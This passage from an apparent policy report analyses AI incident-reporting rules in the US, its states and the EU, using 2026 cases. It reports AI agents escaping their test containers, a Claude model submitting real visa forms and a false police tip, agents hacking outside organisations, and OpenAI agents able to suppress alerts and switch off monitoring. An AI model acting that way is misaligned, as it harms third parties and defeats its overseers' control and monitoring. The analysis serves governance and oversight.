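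The members also asked what internal rules Anthropic has on when staff must escalate an incident to its leaders, and when the company must report one to affected parties, law enforcement, other AI developers or governments. They asked whether Anthropic had followed any such rules. They also wanted to know how often in the past year a model that the company uses internally had acted outside its authorised container, and how many of those events Anthropic had disclosed to an agency, an affected party or the public.

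Anthropic replied on 24 August, the date the members had set. Casar (2026) wrote back on 2 September that the response was insufficient. He complained that Anthropic had not released the logs and had not fully answered most of the questions, including those about escalation rules. He said the reply did not address how many times internal models had left their containers or whether Anthropic had told anyone.

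These descriptions of Anthropic's reply come from Casar, who had already called for a congressional investigation of the company. But he had good reason to press it on escalation. Publishing a rule such as "staff must tell the security team within a day" would help an attacker very little, and customers and officials could later judge whether the company had followed it.

Casar also asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular, its testing partner, had noticed unusual activity before 23 July, including unexpected network traffic. If someone had, the delay of at least 84 days would be partly due to a failure to pass on information. Better monitoring would do little to help if staff already notice warning signs but don't report them outside their team. He asked for full answers by 15 September.

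### The visa forms and the false police tip

In late September Anthropic found more incidents. One of its test models had submitted 20 applications for US visas through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but found the real one when the copy failed to load. The applications were incomplete. The department processed none of them and said the model had not compromised its systems.

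Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder on 18 July. Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. The police have published these dates, which appear in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*.

The tip did no apparent harm because a filter had marked it as spam. The police still said the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip was unacceptable. Nearly 90% of that delay passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, so a strict 72-hour rule would have brought the notice forward by only six days, to 1 October.

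Anthropic told the State Department about the incidents on 8 October and the White House on 9 October, and published a report that evening. It considered them less severe than earlier incidents and described their real-world impact as minimal, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. It also restricted some of its models' internet access during testing.

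### "Not optional"

The White House reacted to Anthropic's call through the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump had announced five days earlier, on 4 October. Before the announcement, he had told the government to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, heads the force. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office.

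The Force's original assignment was to review how companies report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks to federal authorities and recommend improvements within existing law, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks*. Clayton's office favoured voluntary standards over mandatory restrictions.

The statement of 9 October was much more forceful. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) published it in full. The statement said that all AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", repair the harm and cooperate with federal and state law enforcement. The Force called this "not optional" and "a critical national security obligation", and warned that it would not tolerate delayed notification.

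Anthropic found the incidents before the Force existed, so it could not have reported them to the Force in September, but it could have called the State Department sooner. The company told the police and the State Department before it told the Force, which seems sensible because they were the ones who could check their systems for damage.

The Force also told Anthropic to be fully and immediately transparent with the public. Anthropic's report that evening did not name the organisations involved, partly because some of them had asked it not to. If the intruder were a person, immediate publicity would also alert them, but the Force did not distinguish in its statement between telling the public and telling an agency in confidence.

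### Does the demand have any legal force?

The Force referred to a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers but did not cite a statute or regulation. The memorandum was presumably the one-page accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI had signed at the White House on 29 September. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but its standards are voluntary. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, the companies promised internal evaluations, outside audits and reviews by their boards, and agreed to meet regularly to improve safety standards. CBS News does not list a duty to tell the government about an incident among the commitments.

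The Force is an advisory group, so its statement cannot by itself create a legal duty for a private company. Other federal law did not clearly create one either, because a general rule on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure was still under White House review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form*. In mid-November, IBTimes UK reported that the administration had not announced any mandatory reporting requirements. "Demand" is therefore more accurate than "mandate", the word used in the Axios headline.

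Curi and colleagues noted that the Force had not explained how it would enforce the demand or what penalty a company would face for staying silent. The Force's leaders nevertheless have considerable influence over AI companies. Ferguson's commission can investigate businesses for deceiving consumers, and in June the Commerce Department had shown that it could take two models off the market within hours with a single letter. A developer might well treat the demand as binding in practice, regardless of its legal force.

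Hoefer points out that the same powers give a company reasons to say as little as possible, because a plaintiff or prosecutor could use a candid report against it. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the Justice Department has its own AI task force, which coordinates criminal and civil enforcement and is the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. A developer would have to assume that prosecutors might see what it reports.

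Officials may be trying to reduce that fear. The software vendor Emergent reports in *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* that the Force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for AI companies that report critical incidents. The page is weak evidence, and even if it is right, the request would not stop a private lawsuit.

### Emil Michael's unfinished process

The Force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and assigned Michael to build a reporting system for developers. The system is meant to give the government early warning of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues", according to the White House account quoted in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. The members discussed no new laws or rules. The Force also adopted its charter that day, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should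 handle AI, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). The period ends on 12 February 2027.

At a meeting on 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents and sharing cybersecurity information. The White House does not appear to have published those standards, and there is no public sign that the reporting system had opened by early December. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* reports that, under other parts of the accord, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and to have an independent oversight committee meet by 31 January 2027.

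A developer that discovered an intruder in early December would know that the White House expected to be told immediately, but not which channel to use, what form the report should take or what protection it would have. It could call the Force directly, as Anthropic did. Anthropic presumably spent part of the nine days between 28 September and 7 October working out what its model had done, and the Force has not explained how much of that work a company may finish before reporting and still be considered to have reported "immediately".

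Michael's position at the Pentagon could also be a problem for a company fighting the department in court, as Anthropic was in April. Such a company would want to know who at the department could read its reports and whether officials could use them in the case.

### The voluntary practices of 16 October

A day after the Force's meeting, NIST (the US standards agency), NSA and CISA published more detailed advice in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little human supervision. The NIST centre that contributed, CAISSI, appears to be CAISI under a new name.

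The document is about "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set, even if no outside party is affected. The agencies also define a control near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The May observation at OpenAI might have qualified as a near miss.

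Three of the practices concern reporting. A developer should first notify anyone whose systems the agent compromised, including third parties that were not its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with their security staff. It should then meet its legal reporting duties and voluntarily send details of control incidents and near misses to CAISSI and the NSA's corresponding centre, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Finally, it should tell the public where appropriate, "as early as feasible", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Developers can ignore the practices without penalty, but National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company behaved reasonably.

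Some of the advice addresses slow detection, which caused most of the delay in the summer's cases. Developers should keep time-stamped logs that nobody can alter without being noticed, monitor agents as they run, and set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. The reporting channel would be just as useful after an intrusion by a person. Anthropic apparently learned of the April access to Mythos Preview from an outside tip, which might have arrived sooner if there had been an obvious place to send it.

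### Would the April access have counted?

The Discord group's use of Mythos Preview was almost certainly not a control incident. The agencies exclude from that category actions that an "adversarial source" directs, such as when a model follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in its input. A stranger who logs in with a contractor's credentials and asks for a website is also directing the model, and only the stranger breaks a rule when the model complies.

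In an unusual exception, if an unauthorised user asked the model to build a website and it attacked another company's server without being told to, the attack might count as a control incident. Even then, the developer's voluntary report would focus on what the model did, and the agencies might learn little about how the user gained access.

The agencies do mention an older category that fits the April case, the cybersecurity incident. Under existing federal definitions, this includes an event that endangers the confidentiality or integrity of an information system without lawful authority, or that violates its security policies. For these incidents, the practices refer developers to their existing legal duties. In April, Anthropic had no clear federal duty of that kind.

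The Force's demand is broader, and Hoefer likewise reads its remit as wider than the agencies' document. "Incidents involving their models" would naturally include unauthorised use of a restricted model, although the officials who wrote the phrase were responding to a model that had misbehaved. Michael's planned system should cover unauthorised use more clearly, because its list starts with breaches and hacks. Theft of model weights would presumably also count as a breach, even if the model were on general sale.

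If the demand had been in place in April, the White House would have expected Anthropic to call as soon as it heard of the access. If Anthropic first heard on 21 April, the group would still have had the model for two weeks before the call.

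## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, before outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview that April. It requires AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but the April access almost certainly didn't qualify, because nobody reached the model's weights and nobody is known to have been harmed. New York has a similar law with a much shorter reporting deadline, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

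### What California counts as an incident

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee sets out the first three:

1. Someone without authorisation gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
2. A catastrophic risk becomes reality and does harm.
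3. A frontier model gets out of control, and someone dies or is injured because of it.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

*California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere.

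The first item is the one that covers intrusions, and it applies only if someone reaches the weights and a person is killed or injured as a result. The online summary *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* leaves out the requirement of death or injury and lists only "unauthorized transfer/modification of the weights". A security manager who relied on that summary would wrongly conclude that the state requires a report of every theft.

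Only the fourth item can apply before any harm has happened, and it concerns a model that misbehaves, not a person who breaks in.

### Who must report in California, and when

Under California's law, a frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer with revenue above $500 million in the previous year is classed as "large" and has extra duties. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only large ones can be fined for failing to do so. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) instead describes incident reporting as a duty of large developers.

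The developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only after it has hurt somebody, so the 24-hour rule applies too late to prevent the first injury, though it might help prevent later ones.

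A report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and a short description, and must state whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. The developer can amend the report later, which helps when the facts of an intrusion emerge slowly.

The law exempts these reports from the state's Public Records Act, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill. The Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risk to trade secrets and security. The office has no duty to warn software makers or other AI developers. From 1 January 2027 it must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the details anonymised and combined.

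The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that members of the public can also use the reporting channel. The person who tipped off Anthropic in April could therefore have told the state as well, although officials do not have to review reports from the public. According to the law firm O'Melveny, a developer that deploys a new frontier model must also publish a transparency report that includes a way to contact the developer. This may help outsiders reach the company directly.

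The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

### How New York's definition changed

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a much broader trigger. Its list of "safety incidents" included theft of a model's weights and, separately, "unauthorized use of a frontier model". Such an event counted if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even when nobody had been hurt. The original penalties were up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

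Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She proposed replacing it with text almost identical to California's law. Legislators won back a few stronger provisions, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), but the result was essentially California's law with additions. Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 and the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026, eleven days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

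The amended Act uses California's term, "critical safety incident", and appears to follow its definition closely, so unauthorised use by itself no longer seems to count as an incident. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists four items that a report must contain, the same four as in California.

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that New York kept its 72-hour deadline, while California allows 15 days. The difference may be smaller in practice. New York's deadline runs from the developer's "determination" that an incident has occurred, while California's runs from discovery, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A company that investigates for two weeks before making a determination would have until day 17 to report to New York.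 If California treated the first day of that investigation as the discovery, the California report would be due on day 15.

In New York, developers will send their reports to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Those companies already have to report cybersecurity incidents to the department within 72 hours, so it has more experience with this work than most state agencies. The new office can also accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own, according to the law firm Davis Polk. If a suitable federal standard existed, a developer could avoid writing two reports about the same event.

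The amendments to New York's RAISE Act limited the extra duties to developers with high revenue, instead of those that spend heavily on computing, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. They also lowered the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that the final version does not protect whistleblowers or require outside audits.

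California's whistleblower protections mainly cover employees whose job is to assess or manage serious risks. A worker at an outside data-labelling firm, who might have been the first to notice the April access, would probably not qualify.

### The April access under each law

Anthropic is almost certainly a large frontier developer. Its revenue is far above $500 million. It has not published how much computing power it used to train Mythos Preview, but the amount is very unlikely to be below the threshold for a model that capable.

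The case for a duty fails on the next condition, access to the weights, because the group sent requests to a model running on someone else's servers. The law groups access with modification and exfiltration, which suggests that legislators meant access to the files themselves. Even if a court counted a request as access because it makes use of the weights, a duty would still require a death or an injury, and there is no evidence of either.

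None of the remaining items applies. There was no catastrophe. Anthropic lost control of who was using its model, but the model did what its users asked, and "loss of control" also requires an injury. Nothing suggests that the model deceived Anthropic. SB 53 therefore did not require Anthropic to report the access, regardless of when it learned of it.

New York's law was not yet in force. If it had been, the amended version would probably have led to the same result, since the group did not reach the weights. The version passed in June 2025 would have required Anthropic to report within 72 hours if the group's plainly unauthorised use was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That would have been hard to judge. Anthropic could have pointed to the harmless websites, but a regulator could have replied that strangers had found a working route to a model Anthropic considered too dangerous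 to sell.

Whether Illinois's SB 315 covers the April access is less certain. That depends on whether the text applies to unauthorised use of a model or only to access to its weights, and on whether someone must already have been harmed. If Illinois has followed California on either point, its law would not cover the April access either.

Anthropic could still have reported voluntarily to California's Office of Emergency Services, which includes Cal-CSIC, the state cybersecurity centre that published the bulletin of 28 April. But the public-records exemption is written for reports of critical safety incidents. If the event did not meet that definition, Anthropic could not have been sure that the exemption applied, although the state's general exemptions for security information might have covered some of the report. Voluntary reports may therefore have less protection from disclosure than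 required ones.

### Changing one fact at a time

The table compares the April access with three invented variations. It assumes that New York kept California's injury condition when it adopted California's text.

| What happens | California | New York, as passed in June 2025 | New York, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders use the model and harm nobody | No duty | Arguable | No duty |
| Outsiders copy the weights and harm nobody | No duty | Probably a duty | No duty |
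| Outsiders get an attack program from the model and later use it on a hospital, injuring a patient | Probably no duty | Probably a duty | Probably no duty |
| Outsiders copy the weights and use them to attack the hospital, injuring a patient | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |

The case in the second row is the most worrying. A foreign intelligence service could steal the weights of Mythos Preview, and California law would not require a report if nobody had been hurt. Officials would then lose the first hours after the theft, when a warning is most useful.

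In the third row a patient is hurt, but the intruders did not access the weights, so the first item on California's list does not apply. The second item probably doesn't apply either, because one injured patient is far below the threshold of 50 and the definition requires a model to act without meaningful human oversight, whereas a person directed this attack. Even an attack that killed 60 patients might not qualify if a human had planned it and used the model only to write the program.

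A duty clearly applies only in the last row. Suppose that intruders copy the weights on 1 May and the developer finds out on 10 May. On 1 August they use the copy to attack a hospital, and on 20 August the developer learns that its model caused a patient's injury in the attack. If the clock starts on that day, California's deadline is 4 September, 117 days after the developer discovered the theft. New York's is 23 August, twelve days earlier. Both are too late to warn the hospital before the attack. Without the injury condition, California's 15-day limit would have ended on 25 May.

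The developer would also have to connect the attack to its stolen model. It can't see how a stolen copy is used, so it might never make that connection and never be required to file a report.

### When a broken promise matters more than the break-in

Under California's SB 53, a developer can be liable even when it has no incident to report. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights and how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how the company manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework. A company can be fined for failing to follow its framework even if it made no false statements about doing so.

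A developer can violate the law by making a false statement or by breaking its own framework, even if no injury results. Suppose a developer's framework stated that only people it had vetted could use an unreleased model, and contractors then used one for two weeks through a forgotten key. The attorney general could seek a fine even though the developer did not have to report the incident. If the developer made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable at the time, that is a defence to a charge of making a false statement, but not to a charge of breaking the framework.

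Anthropic's biological filters were off for months on platforms for outside workers, and that gap may be a better test of whether the company broke its own framework than the unauthorised access is. If the framework promised those filters on all use of its models, the gap looks more like a broken commitment than the actions of a few intruders do. If it promised them only for public products, there may be no violation.

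Liability of this kind gives a developer a reason to secure its vendors properly. But it does not get a warning to anyone, because the attorney general can enforce it only after learning of the failure. It may also encourage companies to promise less.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents involving its test agents. It was the first lawsuit by a state over these cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

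California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two older laws. Section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public authorities act against a public nuisance, roughly something that endangers or obstructs a whole community. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and put everyone with an internet connection at risk by testing dangerous models in a flawed environment. He wants a court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

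According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. News accounts differ on what the number covers. Grande (2026) describes "at least 80 other cyber incidents" besides the Hugging Face attack, while Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents. The complaint refers more narrowly to loss of control. An agent can escape its limits without attacking anyone, so the figure does not establish that there were 80 attacks.

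The state got this figure through an investigation. Bonta announced the inquiry in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). He now accuses OpenAI of stonewalling and, in the complaint, describes its response as public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the company has not answered the state's "detailed questions", so the full extent of the problem is still unknown. A subpoena can compel a company to disclose information that no reporting rule covers, but only after officials know enough to ask for it, and the company can contest how much it has to hand over.

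OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with misbehaving models, including by publishing technical and independent reports, and that it would keep working with the attorney general. Other developers have had similar incidents, so his complaint about the choice of defendant is fair, but it does not answer the accusation that OpenAI misdescribed its own safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

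### Does SB 53 play a part in the lawsuit?

SB 53 is not one of the two laws at the head of the complaint, and the main news reports of the lawsuit do not mention it. A violation of SB 53 could still become part of an unfair-competition claim, because California courts let the state use Section 17200 against conduct that breaks another law. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its internal policies. SB 53 has a similar rule against breaking a published framework, though the internal policies and the framework may be different documents.

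The older laws have practical advantages for the state. It can show that a company misled its customers without proving a risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and it can ask a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models. SB 53 mainly provides for fines of up to $1 million, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size.

SB 53 may have required OpenAI to report some of the 80 losses of control. Most would not meet the third item on the list, because nobody has reported a death or an injury. The fourth item is more likely to apply. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. If an agent did so by deceiving the company outside a test for deception, and if this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, OpenAI would have had 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services.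 The public cannot check whether it did, because the reports are confidential and the state's first annual summary is not due until 2027.

The attorney general could also hold OpenAI to a more recent promise. On 16 September, Reuters reports, the company published a framework for disclosing incidents and said it would lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". Two months later, the state cited a higher count of incidents than any the company had made public. OpenAI might say that it was still investigating the undisclosed incidents or that many were trivial, but its promise to disclose uncertain cases makes it harder to argue that they were trivial.

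### Are the triggers too narrow?

Supporters of narrow triggers worry that broader ones would overwhelm a small office with reports. Developers deal with stolen passwords and false accounts constantly, and OpenAI alone acts against at least thousands of accounts a week for distillation. If each counted as an incident, officials would struggle to find the few that mattered. With a clear test, such as a death or an injury, companies also know when they have broken the law. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described an earlier draft of SB 53 as a "light-touch approach" that relies on transparency from the largest developers instead of prescribing safety standards. Such a law may also have been the only kind that could pass, since the governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024.

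Critics see the industry's influence. Route Fifty reports that California's law had changed significantly at the request of wealthy AI developers before New York copied it. Their involvement doesn't prove that the definitions are wrong, and developers have some knowledge of what they can report, but they also benefit when an embarrassing theft falls outside the law.

The argument about volume is weak for stolen weights, though it is sound for ordinary accounts. Experts knew of no confirmed public case of stolen weights by the end of 2025, so a duty to report every such theft, whether or not it caused injury, would probably produce at most a handful of reports a year. Reports about restricted models would probably also be few, because these models have far fewer permitted users than a public chatbot. A state could require reports of unauthorised use of only those models, without requiring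 one for every stolen ChatGPT password. Developers might respond by calling fewer models restricted, so the rule would need its own test of which models are dangerous enough to be covered.

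## The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act came closer than California's SB 53 to requiring Anthropic to report the April access. Anthropic has signed a code of practice under the Act that sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights. The deadline apparently applies whether or not anyone is hurt. But strangers' use of Mythos Preview through a contractor's access probably did not count as a serious breach under the code, and the Act may not have covered the model in April.

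### Two separate duties to report

Article 73 of the Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to the national authority in the country where the incident happened. Article 55 requires companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

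Both articles rely on the same definition of a serious incident, which Sidhu and colleagues quote. An incident or malfunction of an AI system must lead, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

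Article 73 requires a report within 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm. Article 55 requires a report "without undue delay" but sets no fixed number of days.

Article 73 has little to apply to for now, because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The postponement does not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out. Article 55 is therefore the main provision for a developer that discovers unauthorised access to a restricted model.

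### The code's deadlines

Independent experts wrote the code to help developers comply with the Act. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets specific deadlines for what the Act requires "without undue delay". These deadlines match those in Article 73, except that the chapter adds one category.

| What the incident led to | Article 73, high-risk systems | The code, general-purpose models |
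|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including copied weights | No such category | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

The code's reporting deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident. A suspicion "with reasonable likelihood" that the model caused the harm is enough, so the developer can't wait for proof. The deadlines allow for "exceptional circumstances", which the commitment on incident reporting doesn't define.

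The code uses the term "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" for thefts by people as well as escapes by a model. The definition includes cases where an unauthorised person gains access to the weights or "associated assets" in their secure storage, even if the person doesn't copy them. Stolen design secrets might count as associated assets if the developer kept them in that storage. The messages that a hacker read on OpenAI's staff forum in 2023 probably would not count.

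This category makes a large difference when nobody has yet been hurt. Suppose again that intruders copy a model's weights on 1 May, the developer finds out on 10 May, and the intruders use the copy to injure a hospital patient on 1 August. The code would require the first report by 15 May, 78 days before the attack. California's deadline in the earlier version of this example was 4 September.

### What the reports contain

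The first report must give the start and end dates of the incident, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its role. The developer must also describe its response and any action it recommends to the authorities. It can omit details it does not yet know if it records that they are missing.

The recommendations could help after an intrusion, since the developer may know which software makers or cloud companies need a warning. But the code does not oblige the AI Office to pass one on.

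Until the incident is resolved, the developer must send an interim report at least every four weeks. An incident counts as resolved when the developer has repaired the harm where possible and dealt with the related risks. The final report is due within 60 days of that point. It must include a root-cause analysis, which covers the inputs to the model and any safeguards that failed, and any relevant patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses.

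A developer must keep the information it gathers for at least five years. This requirement does not help if the developer has already deleted the intruder's requests, as Anthropic might after 30 days. The drafters noted that evidence may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of an incident, and asked companies to start keeping records beforehand.

They also asked developers to check media reports and social media for incidents and to tell users and other outsiders where to report them.

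The Act makes reports to the AI Office confidential, and under the code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a page by the law firm act legal, compares this with EU data-protection law, under which reporting a breach does not automatically lead to a penalty, but cautions that it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold in practice.

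### Who has signed, and what signing changes

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 signatories in April 2026, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, but that chapter contains the incident deadlines. Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba were not on the list.

Signing the code of practice gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods. However, following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

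A company that has not signed the code still has the same legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes the choice as signing the code or complying with its three chapters by other means. If Meta, which has not signed, lost the weights of an advanced model and reported the theft after three weeks, the Commission could not simply apply the code's five-day deadline. It would have to argue that three weeks was an undue delay, and would presumably point out that Meta's main competitors had agreed to five days.

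### The Commission's powers since August

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, get access to a model to test it and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) adds that the AI Office can restrict a model's availability in the EU, or have the developer withdraw or recall it. Anthropic may therefore have had a duty to report in April, but the Commission could not yet investigate or fine it for failing to do so.

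The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers before the Office, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, a Saturday. In one set, the Office asked developers how they protect their models from physical, human and AI-related threats, whether they let outsiders test them and how they monitor models after release. The other set concerned copyright and training data.

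The Commission has not named the companies that received its requests. If Anthropic received the security questions, it may have had to describe how it controls contractors' access, four months after the Discord group used Mythos Preview. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that by 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, and notes that a request does not mean a company has broken the law.

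*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 14 October 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, which relays the Euronews report, the Commission had found the information the companies volunteered insufficient and asked for more. It had not yet found a breach or imposed a penalty, and there is no public sign that it had done either by early December.

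### Which incidents companies reported

In July, when the Commission did not yet have any enforcement powers, OpenAI and Anthropic each told it about their testing incidents before telling the public. Commission officials confirmed this in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI disclosed its incident publicly a day after it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, so it must have told the Commission within about a day, well inside the code's five-day limit.

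OpenAI did not file a formal report about another incident, in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) and said the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv presents the missing report as a failure to follow EU rules, but also notes that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. OpenAI may have judged that this one was not severe enough.

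The two cases suggest that developers will promptly tell the Commission about an incident that is about to become public anyway. They are weaker evidence of what a company would do about an incident it could keep to itself. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

The AI Office also has limited capacity to act on reports. It employs around 125 people, and it took months for the EU to test Anthropic's Mythos, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, wants the office to have more technical staff and political backing. If Anthropic had reported the April access, the AI Office, like CISA, would have had to assess the danger without being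 able to test the model.

### Was Mythos Preview on the EU market?

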